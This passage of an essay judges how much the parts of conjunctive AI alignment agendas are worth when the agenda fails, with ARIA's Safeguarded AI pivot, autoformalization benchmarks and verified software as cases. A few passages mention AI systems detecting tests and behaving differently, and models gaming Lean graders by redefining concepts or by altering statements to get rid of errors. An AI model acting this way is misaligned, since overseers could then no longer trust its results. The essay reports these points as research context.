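# What the parts of an alignment agenda are worth if the whole fails

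## Agendas that need every part, and what can be left over

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including in untested situations and when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. Most work in the field belongs to some research agenda, a plan that ties several problems to one aim and explains how solving them would achieve it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a quick annual survey, sorts the field into about 70 agendas. The borders between them are loose, since Arb Research groups papers by shared methods, shared aims or just a shared circle of people. Its examples range from the AI company Anthropic's tightly organised study of circuits inside neural networks to the "enormous, leaderless" work of adjusting models through training, which occupies most of the industry.

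Some agendas are useful piece by piece, while others deliver their main benefit only if every part works. The latter are usually called *conjunctive*. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works mostly on theory, uses the word in an overview of its research. Subproblems combine conjunctively when researchers must solve all of them to solve the main problem, and disjunctively when solving any one is enough.

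ARC's plan needs several parts to all succeed. ARC wants to estimate how often an AI model would do something catastrophic by analysing the network itself, without waiting for the catastrophe to turn up in tests, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher gives a rough list of what this requires: a way to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a way to spot the structure that training adds to those weights, a way to handle messy real-world inputs, and a mathematical definition of good behaviour to train towards. A fifth item, a detector for outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, is optional. Progress on the four required items is very uneven. ARC already has an algorithm for estimating behaviour from weights that beats random sampling on one simple kind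 of network. The definition of good behaviour has had very little recent attention, and the researcher considers it the most neglected part of the agenda.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) describes the same structure in production, where a series of tasks must all succeed for the product to have its full value. The title refers to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer also mentions clothes with slight imperfections, which sell at half price, so a single mistake can remove anything from half of a product's value to all of it. Unlike the shuttle's components, the working parts of a research agenda survive when the whole fails. A correct proof stays correct, and a program still runs. What those parts are then worth is a separate question from whether the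 agenda was a good bet.

### The arithmetic

If an agenda has three independent parts, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry on models of catastrophe, points out that the chance of several things all happening can never be higher than the chance of the least likely one. When the parts are independent, it is usually much lower.

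People tend to underestimate how fast the odds of success fall when every part has to work. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which subjects could bet on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red. Most chose the seven draws, a bet that wins 48% of the time, against 50% for the single draw. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people starting from the 90% and adjusting down too little. They apply the finding to planning, since a project such as developing a new product also needs each of a series of events to occur, and conclude that planners will be too optimistic about finishing.

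The agenda in the example fails seven times in eight, but how much useful work is left after a failure depends on how the parts relate and on the order in which people attempt them.

| Parts finished | Independent, all attempted | Independent, attempted in turn until one fails | Parts that succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 50% | 50% |
| One | 37.5% | 25% | 0% |
| Two | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
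| All three | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% |

If the researchers attempt all three parts even after one fails, six failures in seven leave at least one finished part. If they work through the parts in order and stop at the first failure, only three in seven do. If the parts are so closely linked that they all succeed or all fail, the whole agenda has a 50% chance of success, but a failure leaves nothing. So the links that make a conjunctive agenda more likely to succeed also reduce what is left if it fails. Real agendas fall between the columns, because their parts share staff, assumptions and often a theory.

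Defence in depth, by contrast, needs only one safeguard to work. Its supporters concede that no single technique guarantees safety, so they layer several. Three independent safeguards that each work half the time will all fail only 12.5% of the time. That chance is higher if the safeguards tend to fail together, so Dung and Mai, in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether today's alignment techniques fail independently or share failure modes.

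There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the 12.5%. First, researchers can try again. If each of the three parts has two independent routes to success, each with a 50% chance, the chance for a part rises to 75% and the chance for the whole to about 42%. Second, the number of parts is partly arbitrary. *AI doom is not only disjunctive*, a forum essay on forecasting AI catastrophe, makes the general point that any event can be split into as many "ands" and "ors" as one likes. Splitting each of the three parts into two steps, each with a 71% chance, leaves the chance for the whole at about 12.5% but raises the expected number of finished pieces from one and a half to more than four, without anyone doing more work. A funder therefore learns very little from counting finished pieces unless somebody could use them.

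### Three ways an agenda ends

One part of an agenda can prove impossible. ARC's approach, for example, needs every behaviour of a model to be explainable, at least if it is to work in the worst case. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle and acknowledges that counterexamples to it could present obstacles. No counterexample has defeated the agenda so far, and ARC's executive director, on returning to the job, called it "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*. When a part proves impossible, the damage to the other parts depends on whether they relied on it. A dataset that assumed the missing theory may be useless, while software that was planned alongside the theory but didn't use it is unaffected.

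Outside developments can make part of an agenda unnecessary. In 2025 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) stopped one part of its Safeguarded AI programme, for which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page had advertised £18m, and kept the toolkit from another. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected many of the capabilities in question to arrive soon "by default" from ordinary AI progress. Such developments may also make some of an agenda's finished tools unnecessary and others more useful than before.

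An agenda can also fail because its backers drop it. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a four-year plan called Superalignment and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) reported that the company had abandoned the programme. Arb Research found no named successor in late 2025. An ending like this gives almost no evidence about whether the parts would have worked, but it tends to leave them half built, with nobody paid to maintain them.

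### Components and what they are worth

A *component* is a part of an agenda that somebody can finish and hand over separately, such as a tool, method, dataset, proof or piece of software. Its *standalone value* is what it is worth if its agenda fails or the agenda's backers drop it. Two other terms help to avoid overstating that value. The *baseline* is the simpler or cheaper method that a component must beat to be worth using. The *counterfactual share* is the fraction of a component's use that would not have happened without the agenda.

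Suppose a failed agenda leaves behind a program that finds 95 of every 100 bugs in a piece of software, and 40 companies use it. If a free older program finds 90 of the 100, the new one adds only five. If 30 of the 40 companies would have had an equivalent from somewhere else by now, the agenda made a difference at only ten. Its legacy is then finding five more bugs per hundred at ten companies, which may still be worth having but is much less than you would guess from the number of users.

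Many alignment components are tools for formal proof, which has a vocabulary of its own.

A *formal proof* is written in a precise symbolic language, and every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by an explicit rule. This makes it longer and more tedious to write than an ordinary journal proof, which leaves some steps for a competent reader to fill in, but it lets a computer check the proof. *Formal verification* is proving in this way that a program, a chip or a control system meets a written description of what it should do.

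A *proof checker*, such as Lean, is a program that reads a formal proof and accepts or rejects it. Its kernel makes that decision, so mistakes elsewhere in the software cannot let a false proof through, and the kernel is usually small enough for people to inspect closely. In his interview with ARIA, Dalrymple contrasts proofs, which have to cover every case, with ordinary tests, which code can pass by handling only the cases they contain. Few people write formal proofs fluently, so *autoformalization*, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics or requirements into a language that a proof checker can read, would remove much of the labour.

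A *specification* is the written description that a system has to meet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international agenda-setting report, separates specification, which defines a system's purpose, from verification, which assesses whether the system works as specified. A system can pass verification and still do the wrong thing if its specification is incomplete. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that discards its input and returns an empty list meets it, and a proof checker will accept the proof. That specification is easy to fix by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input. But nobody knows how to write a specification for "do not harm people", and a machine-checked proof does not help with that.

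### Four questions

The value of a leftover component depends partly on whether anyone finished it, meaning that a stranger could pick it up: the software runs, the dataset is available, the checker accepts the proof, or a paper describes a method in enough detail for others to repeat it. Some parts never get close to this. ARC's optional fifth item, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, is meant to flag cases where a model's output has a different internal cause than it did in trusted cases. The ARC researcher concedes that nobody has yet turned this hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. Work on an abandoned part may still have trained good researchers or given someone an idea, but such benefits are very hard to trace.

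If someone with a different purpose relies on a component, that is good evidence that it has value outside the agenda. Use by the original team, or by a sister project with the same aim, shows little because it may stop when the agenda does. Citations are weak evidence of outside use, since a paper can collect hundreds from people who never ran the code.

Whether a method beats the baseline often depends on which baseline one picks. In a study of small language models, ARC found that its own method for estimating the probability of very rare outputs did better than plain random sampling, but no better than methods that search for inputs which trigger the behaviour. The fair comparison is with whatever a competent user would otherwise use, which is rarely the weakest method available.

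The hardest of the four questions is whether someone would have built the tool anyway, because we can't observe the world without the agenda. Evidence comes from rival tools that appeared at about the same time, from companies with their own reasons to build it, and sometimes from the people in charge, as when Dalrymple expected capabilities to arrive by default. Often someone would have built it later, and the agenda then gets credit for the time in between. If people use a tool equally in each of ten years and a substitute would have appeared after two, the counterfactual share is 20%.

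A component can do well on all four questions and still have done harm, so standalone value can be negative. People in alignment have long worried that most research that helps people steer AI systems also helps them build stronger ones. ARIA plans to release its proof toolkit as open source, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their next models on it, which he regards as a win for both sides. Someone who thinks AI companies are already moving too fast could agree with him about every fact and still consider that use harmful. A component may also be safe only when combined with other parts of the agenda. For example, a tool that finds inputs on which a model misbehaves is useful to a developer who then repairs the model. If the agenda ends before anyone has worked out how to make the repair, attackers can still use the tool to find those inputs.

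## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme keeps its toolkit and drops the rest

ARIA published its plan for Safeguarded AI in early 2024 and backed it with £59m. It wanted to show that very capable AI systems could help run electricity grids, supply chains or clinical trials under strict safety guarantees. According to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024), ARIA compared these guarantees to the safety standards of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The plan had six parts: a model of the world, a safety specification, an AI that produces solutions together with proofs, a verifier, a rule for deploying AI, and an international agreement to follow that rule.

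### The 2024 design

The theory comes from a position paper with 17 authors, including David Dalrymple, who designed the programme, and Nora Ammann, who now directs it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing cannot establish that a very capable AI system is safe. Testers can miss a failure. ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day. A system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

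They want a mathematical guarantee instead of tests, and it has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies auditable evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Without a world model, a verifier can check only a system's outputs, and whether an output harms anyone depends on its effects.

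Suppose a program controls the water level in a tank that overflows at 7 metres. Each minute, the program halves the distance between the level and a target of 4 metres. If the level starts between 3 and 5 metres, that distance is at most 1 metre and only shrinks, so it can never reach the 3 metres needed for an overflow. The distance serves as a *certificate*, a mathematical object that is easy to check once somebody has found it. A checker only has to confirm that the distance starts small enough and never grows, regardless of who or what proposed the certificate.

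For systems that involve chance, a certificate can be a quantity that is never negative and never rises on average. If it starts at 1 and an accident would need it to reach 1,000, the chance of an accident is at most one in 1,000. But these results apply only to the world model. If the engineers left out a second pipe that fills the tank, the tank may overflow even though the proof is valid.

ARIA's 2024 thesis turned the framework into a procedure for deploying AI, which it called a "gatekeeper". For an electricity grid, AI models would help engineers write a world model of the grid and a specification, such as a limit on the chance of a blackout. ARIA wanted specifications to count only harm beyond what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. A training process would then turn a general-purpose model into a narrow controller that is easy to verify. Another model would search for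 a proof that the controller meets the specification, and the controller would go into use only if a proof checker accepted the proof. Software would then keep comparing incoming data with the world model, and a more cautious backup controller would take over whenever the main one failed verification.

The sixth part, the agreement, was political. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade the main players in AI to use their most powerful systems only behind such safeguards. In a simplified game-theoretic model, ARIA assumed that these players at the time expected the safe route to take 30 years of research and earn 3% of the profits of unconstrained AI, so none of them would want to cooperate. A successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%, making cooperation a rational choice.

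### Which parts depended on which

ARIA divided the research into tooling, machine learning and applications. The tooling teams would build the languages for models, specifications and proofs, along with the software to store and check them. A single machine-learning organisation would adapt the most capable general AI systems to write the models and proofs and to train verifiable controllers. The application teams would use the tools and AI systems in real industries.

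ARIA had planned for these teams to depend closely on each other's work. Under the timetable in its June 2025 call for proposals, the theorists would hand over the definition of the languages in September 2026 so that software teams could implement them. The machine-learning organisation would approve the software teams' requirements and take over maintenance of their code in 2027. The application teams would deliver products or pilot deployments by the end of that year.

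These dependencies ran mostly one way, however. Any AI system or person able to write in the language could use the tooling, including its proof checker, but a gatekeeper could not exist without a language and a checker. The international agreement needed convincing demonstrations, and the demonstrations needed everything else. ARIA wrote in 2024 that the programme would be valuable if any one of its three demonstrations succeeded, and that success in all three would show a path to safe "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to transform society. But an application could hardly succeed without working tools, so the three chances of partial success were far from independent.

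### Doubts about the design

Most of the criticism concerned the world model and the specification. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the position paper's co-authors, treats two critiques as the most substantive: the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, and *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, by Andrew Dickson.

One complaint was that advocates believed they could prove a failure rate of 0% for complex AI software in the physical world. Agustín Martinez Suñe, who has since joined ARIA's programme team, replied that a specification can include probabilities of harm, so the approach does not depend on a 0% failure rate. Dalrymple and colleagues' paper supports him, since it counts an upper bound on the probability of harm as a guarantee.

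The objection about world models is harder to answer. The guarantee requires a model that covers every effect relevant to safety, and where an exact model is out of reach, Dalrymple and colleagues want one that includes too much rather than too little. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that such a model could be both feasible and informative. A model that allows for everything a city's residents might do also allows for disasters that no controller could prevent, so nothing passes verification. The same commenter thought monitoring for anomalies was an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This second point is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the world model and monitoring is how an operator would find out that the model was wrong.

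Another comment under the same reply asked how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology, or a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it. The commenter also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if AI were confined to tasks where verification works. ARIA had in effect chosen to confine AI in this way, since its 2024 criteria for applications favoured problems that scientists already understand in principle and can predict, but that are difficult because they have many moving parts. It also assumed that the safe route would have to deliver only a little over 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value to make an agreement attractive. Nobody has shown that verified systems could reach even that share.

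A more sympathetic commenter thought that most of the proposal would work only with AI so good that the plan no longer mattered, but that enough of it was "salvageable" to be useful, particularly for software security. ARIA ended up close to that position.

### The pivot

ARIA had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing proposals for the machine-learning organisation. It then invited full applications of 30 to 50 pages for the single £18m award. Applicants had to set up or host a non-profit in the UK and show that other funders would commit at least £3.6m. The deadline was 1 October 2025.

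Close to that date, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody. According to ARIA's interview with him, the agency's chief technology officer then asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. Dalrymple said the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected, so a dedicated team would now add much less than he had thought when the programme began. ARIA had already raised this issue in its call for applications, which asked applicants to predict how much of their progress would come from general improvements in AI.

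ARIA gave its other reason later, in the revised thesis of May 2026. It says that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that it will therefore work on making society more resilient. Faster AI progress alone would have made the original plan cheaper, since ARIA could have used other people's models behind its gatekeeper. But without that consensus, the gatekeeper no longer had a point as a general rule for powerful AI.

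ARIA also changed the programme's applications, cancelling the next phase of work on physical infrastructure and moving the focus to cybersecurity. Existing projects could run to their planned end. ARIA had intended to demonstrate a much safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot service. This strategy was based on the assumption that developers might not make dangerous models openly available, which ARIA now says events have proved false.

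In November 2025 ARIA said its conviction in the programme's vision "remains unchanged". This is fair if the vision is AI whose work people can check mathematically. It is harder to accept if the vision includes the original theory of how the programme would reduce the risk from advanced AI, which relied on the main players agreeing to hold back. When Ammann took over as director and Dalrymple became an adviser, ARIA said the core mission was unchanged and described it as building a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI, but in 2024 the toolkit had been one part of the mission.

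### What the toolkit consists of

ARIA moved the £18m into tooling, a large increase given that an earlier funding call had offered £14.2m for all the work on the toolkit's infrastructure and user interface, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of the call, *ARIA*. The 2026 thesis divides the tooling into four strands: theory, infrastructure, interaction between people and AI, and the social and legal conditions for using the results. ARIA also renumbered its technical areas, so "Technical Area 2" means machine learning in the original plan and applications in the new one.

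The theorists are trying to define a common language for models, specifications and certificates. A power grid, for example, combines switches that are on or off, currents that vary continuously, unpredictable demand and perhaps a neural network as controller. Specialised modelling languages already exist for many of these, and ARIA wants a foundation in which people can express and combine them. ARIA has funded 22 projects on the theory, many of them in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. It wants the projects to produce a single definition about as long as a dissertation. ARIA compares the most ambitious form of this goal to the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, which became the basis of the SQL database language.

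The infrastructure is a kind of database for this material. Today's proof software stores proofs as text files for people to edit, while ARIA wants to store them as structured objects that many AI agents can change in parallel, each on its own copy. The database could accept a theorem only if it comes with a proof that passes the checker. It would also store certificates with the models they apply to, and keep the counterexamples when a certificate fails so that AI agents can learn from them.

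The other two strands deal with problems a proof checker cannot solve. Once AI agents do most of the proving, mistakes are most likely to survive in the specifications and assumptions, so the interaction teams work on ways to help people write these and to expose hidden assumptions and edge cases. The remaining strand covers who decides how much risk is acceptable and how a regulator could know that a proof applies to the system a company has installed.

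ARIA, which designed the original agenda, now says the toolkit is meant to close the gap between how fast AI agents write software and how fast people can verify it. It expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends in late 2027, so it is counting on the toolkit to be useful without the rest of the agenda.

Cybersecurity comes first because the modelling problem is much smaller there. In its May 2026 call, ARIA argues that attacks carried out purely by sending data to a machine have a bounded surface, which people can in principle describe completely. A specification for network software does not need a theory of human psychology. The guarantee is also narrower, because ARIA's definition excludes tricking employees, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels (leaks through, for example, a chip's power use). ARIA estimates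 that attacks within its definition account for 30 to 40% of the cost of cybercrime.

The call offered £20m for three to six teams to build verified software and one independent "red team" to attack it. Work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for the attack, and one for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann calls getting specifications right for a real system "genuinely hard", and the red team is partly meant to find what the specifications leave out.

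By early December 2026, ARIA was funding eight projects with £22m. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's programme page did not yet list any verified software from them, which is unsurprising because the earliest start date was September. ARIA is still accepting proposals and reviews them every quarter.

### The four questions, part by part

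The table gives the position in early December 2026. The last column is a judgement about what would have happened without ARIA.

| Part of the 2024 plan | Finished? | Outside users? | Better than the baseline? | Would others have built it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-model and specification languages | Under way | None reported | Too early to tell | Partly; less likely for physical systems |
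| AI that writes models and finds proofs | Cancelled before the main award | None | Unlikely to stay ahead of general models | Largely yes |
| Verifier and its infrastructure | Under way | None reported | Must beat existing proof checkers | Partly |
| Gatekeeper for deploying AI | No | None | Untested | Probably not soon |
| International agreement | No | None | Does not apply | Probably not |

The machine-learning part lost its value on the fourth question. ARIA says that its programmes should pursue things "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention", and by late 2025 much of this part no longer qualified. Later events support the decision to cancel. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that the company's model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.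 In November, Google DeepMind announced a proof covering the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. The next section discusses how far such proofs can be trusted, but two large companies were willing to pay for this work themselves.

They have not replaced everything that ARIA cancelled. The £18m would also have paid for methods of training controllers that come with safety bounds, and for a secure non-profit whose board would decide which results were safe to publish. Dalrymple expected "many" of the capabilities to arrive by default, so some may not. Verifying an encryption library is weak evidence that anyone is training verifiable controllers for power grids.

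The same progress made the tooling more valuable, because better AI systems can write more proofs, and people then need help storing them, checking them reliably and judging whether the specifications mean what they should. But the tooling also faces stronger competition. DeepMind's team did most of its work in Lean, and its AI agents wrote the formal definitions of the processor's instructions that the proof needed. For ordinary software, ARIA's toolkit therefore has to be better than Lean, an established language that leading companies already use. The case for the toolkit is stronger for systems that combine physical equipment, chance and neural networks, because fewer companies are working on them and the theory is less mature.

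This makes cybersecurity an awkward choice, because verified software could be useful soonest there, but other people are also most likely to build it there anyway. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, names three start-ups working on software verification, alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. Clark Barrett, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, co-founded one of the start-ups, &Truth. ARIA can still make a difference by choosing targets that matter more to the public than to customers, and by paying an independent team to attack the results. But it probably adds less to what would happen anyway in cybersecurity than it would have in, say, grid control.

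The dropped applications also produced a library of mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains. A team led by the start-up HASH built it and interviewed more than 80 people who work in those supply chains. ARIA says the team is now working with industrial partners. The models could help planners even without the gatekeeper, but a company would have to compare them with its existing planning software to know whether they work better.

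Much less remains of the gatekeeper and the agreement than of the toolkit. One of the new projects concerns containing AI agents, which is related to the gatekeeper's purpose but is far smaller. An international agreement has little value until enough of the important players join, so partial progress would have left nothing comparable to a working program.

The cancellation also left nobody to maintain the toolkit's code from 2027, which was to be the machine-learning organisation's job. ARIA lists maintenance, documentation and governance of the open-source software among its unresolved questions. If nobody takes on this work after the programme ends, the toolkit may have few users even if it is finished.

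## Autoformalization and verified software outside alignment

ARIA expects its proof toolkit to stay useful after the rest of Safeguarded AI has ended. Most work on machine-checked proof was never part of an alignment plan. Mathematicians use proof checkers to test their results, and engineers use formal verification to build software that is hard to break into. Their experience is the best guide to how useful these tools are on their own.

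### From an English sentence to a checked proof

To translate "The sum of two even numbers is even" into a form a proof checker can process, the translator has to choose what kind of numbers these are and define "even." One reasonable choice is to use the integers, including negative ones, and to count an integer as even if it is twice some integer. The sentence then becomes "For any integers a and b, if a = 2m for some integer m and b = 2n for some integer n, then a + b = 2k for some integer k."

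In Lean, the statement fills the first three lines and the proof fills the last three:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Int)
    (ha : ∃ m : Int, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n : Int, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k : Int, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The sign ∃ means "there is", and `ha` and `hb` are names for the two assumptions. The proof takes the numbers m and n from the assumptions and uses m + n as the k in the conclusion. The command `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple integer arithmetic, shows that 2m + 2n equals 2(m + n). Lean turns the whole proof into elementary logical steps, and its kernel checks each one.

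An autoformalization system has to translate the English statement into Lean and write the proof. Lean's kernel checks the proof against the Lean statement, but no part of Lean checks that statement against the English.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose the translator mistakenly writes ∀, which means "for every", instead of ∃ in the assumption about a. The theorem now applies only to a number a that equals 2m for every integer m. No such number exists, because it would have to be both 0 (taking m = 0) and 2 (taking m = 1). Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, and it would also accept a proof that the sum is odd. No error message appears, so only someone who reads the statement will notice the mistake.

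*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how often AI systems mistranslate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. It counted a translation as faithful only if it compiled (Lean accepted it as well formed) and two AI judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. This method agreed with the human majority on 54 of the 59 translations that people also reviewed.

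An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, could search Lean's library and test its drafts. It produced compiling translations for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% also satisfied the judges. Human reviewers confirmed that most of this gap came from real translation errors. Zhang and colleagues then tested the agent with different combinations of its tools removed. Feedback from Lean accounted for most of the improvement in compiling, but nearly half of the extra translations that compiled had the wrong meaning. An AI can easily change what a statement means while rewriting it to get rid of error messages.

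Newer models do far better. With one attempt, no tools and GPT-5.2 as the only judge, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 21% of the statements, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both released in September 2026, each succeeded on 83%. A follow-up review attributed only 4 of the newer models' 54 rejected translations to real errors, which would mean these models rarely mistranslate textbook mathematics. But Opus 5.5 was one of the two models that did the review, so it was partly judging its own translations.

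### What AI systems can prove

Lean's feedback is a much safer guide when people supply the formal statement. For *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) had human experts write and check formal versions of 341 theorems from advanced mathematical texts. An AI agent then had to turn each textbook proof into a Lean proof for no more than $200 per theorem. Astra completed 281, including 66 that none of the other eight models managed. All nine models failed on 59.

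Most of the difficulty was in the groundwork. About 94% of the proof code in Astra's solutions consisted of supporting definitions and smaller results that were missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The agents also relied heavily on trial and error. On the 230 tasks with a single gap to fill, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 when it could test its drafts and six when it had to answer on the first attempt.

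Arnal and colleagues had to guard against cheating, because a model proficient in Lean can make a theorem trivial by redefining one of its key concepts. Their grading software copies the model's files into a clean workspace, confirms that the original statement and definitions are unchanged, and checks the proof with a second, independent kernel.

The second kernel is a sensible precaution. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a screenshot of a bogus proof that Lean had marked as correct. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, including the version that AutoformBench uses. Lean's developers have since written a patch. A bogus proof can pass two independent kernels only if it can exploit a flaw in each.

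Dafny and Verus, two languages designed for writing verified software, pass much of the proving to an automatic solver, and the programmer adds hints where the solver gets stuck. Lean usually requires a more explicit proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports how leading general-purpose models did on a benchmark covering all three languages. *AlgoVeri* (2026) allows a more direct comparison by posing the same classic algorithms in each language. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) then applied a specialised Lean system to AlgoVeri's 77 tasks.

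| Test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmark, solved by at least one model | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| *AlgoVeri* tasks, Gemini 3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| *AlgoVeri* tasks, *Goedel-Code-Prover* | – | – | 62.3% |

The 7.8% score comes from a small general model and the 62.3% from a purpose-built system, but the jump shows that the low Lean scores were not a limit of the language. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs for which the AI must supply the missing hints, *AxDafny* (2026) reports success on 92.7%, compared with 50.6% for a method published in 2024. The same system still struggles on a harder set of competition problems.

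AI still finds it easier to write code that passes tests than to prove the code correct. In *WybeCoder* (2026), the share of problems with AI-written code that passed the tests rose quickly to nearly 100%, while the share with a finished proof rose much more slowly. These benchmarks also largely supply the specification, which is often the hardest part to get right in real use.

### Mathematics

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. A community project led by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been working on one since 2024 and expected to need years. According to Anthropic, dozens of Claude agents completed the proof in 11 days with only occasional instructions from a person. The proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size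 of Mathlib, and took about six billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

People don't need to read all 13 million lines to trust the proof. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the theorem, and an automatic comparison showed that Claude had proved the same statement. It is short enough for any mathematician to check by eye, and Buzzard confirmed that the proof assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem is close to an ideal case for a proof checker because its statement is so much shorter than its proof.

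OpenAI's manuscripts are a messier case. On 6 October 2026 the company released 722 manuscripts generated by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version by late November.

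OpenAI withdrew three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error in one paper had also undermined the other two. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought the company should have announced the Lean-verified papers first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, judged seven relevant and found that only one of these had a Lean proof. When a model can produce hundreds of papers at once, machine-checked proofs help mathematicians decide which ones deserve their time.

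Formal verification can support a theorem without supporting the written proof that mathematicians are trying to learn from. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and another 17 hours to formalize and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still believes the Lean code contains a genuine solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs.

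### seL4 and the vehicles nobody could hack

Verified software has a longer practical record than autoformalization. Researchers had been trying to build provably secure operating systems since the 1970s, and seL4 was the first component of this kind that others could use widely. A team at the Australian research organisation NICTA, later renamed Data61, built it. seL4 is a microkernel (unrelated to the kernel of a proof checker), the small core of an operating system that must run with full control of the machine.

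*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a proof that the microkernel's C code does what its specification requires in every case, which rules out common security holes such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Other proofs show that the microkernel enforces its access rules and that an engineer can configure it so that software in one partition cannot interfere with software in another. A further proof covers the compiled program, so users do not have to trust the compiler.

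Verifying the microkernel took much more work than writing it. The code is about 10,000 lines of C, and the proof is about 480,000 lines. Designing and writing the microkernel took two person-years, and proving it correct took 11, plus nine spent improving the proof tools. Verification slowed it only slightly. A standard message between programs takes 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 on an unverified rival.

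seL4 was one of two verified systems that persuaded DARPA, the US military's research agency, to fund High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). HACMS aimed to produce vehicles without the software bugs that remote attackers exploit. Its engineers developed their methods on a small quadcopter with open-source software and then applied them to a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. DARPA also hired a red team of professional hackers to attack the vehicles at the start and after each of three 18-month phases. These attackers had the source code and all the documentation, but they could not touch the vehicles physically, and DARPA assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

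At the start, the red team had six weeks and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. It could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the aircraft itself.

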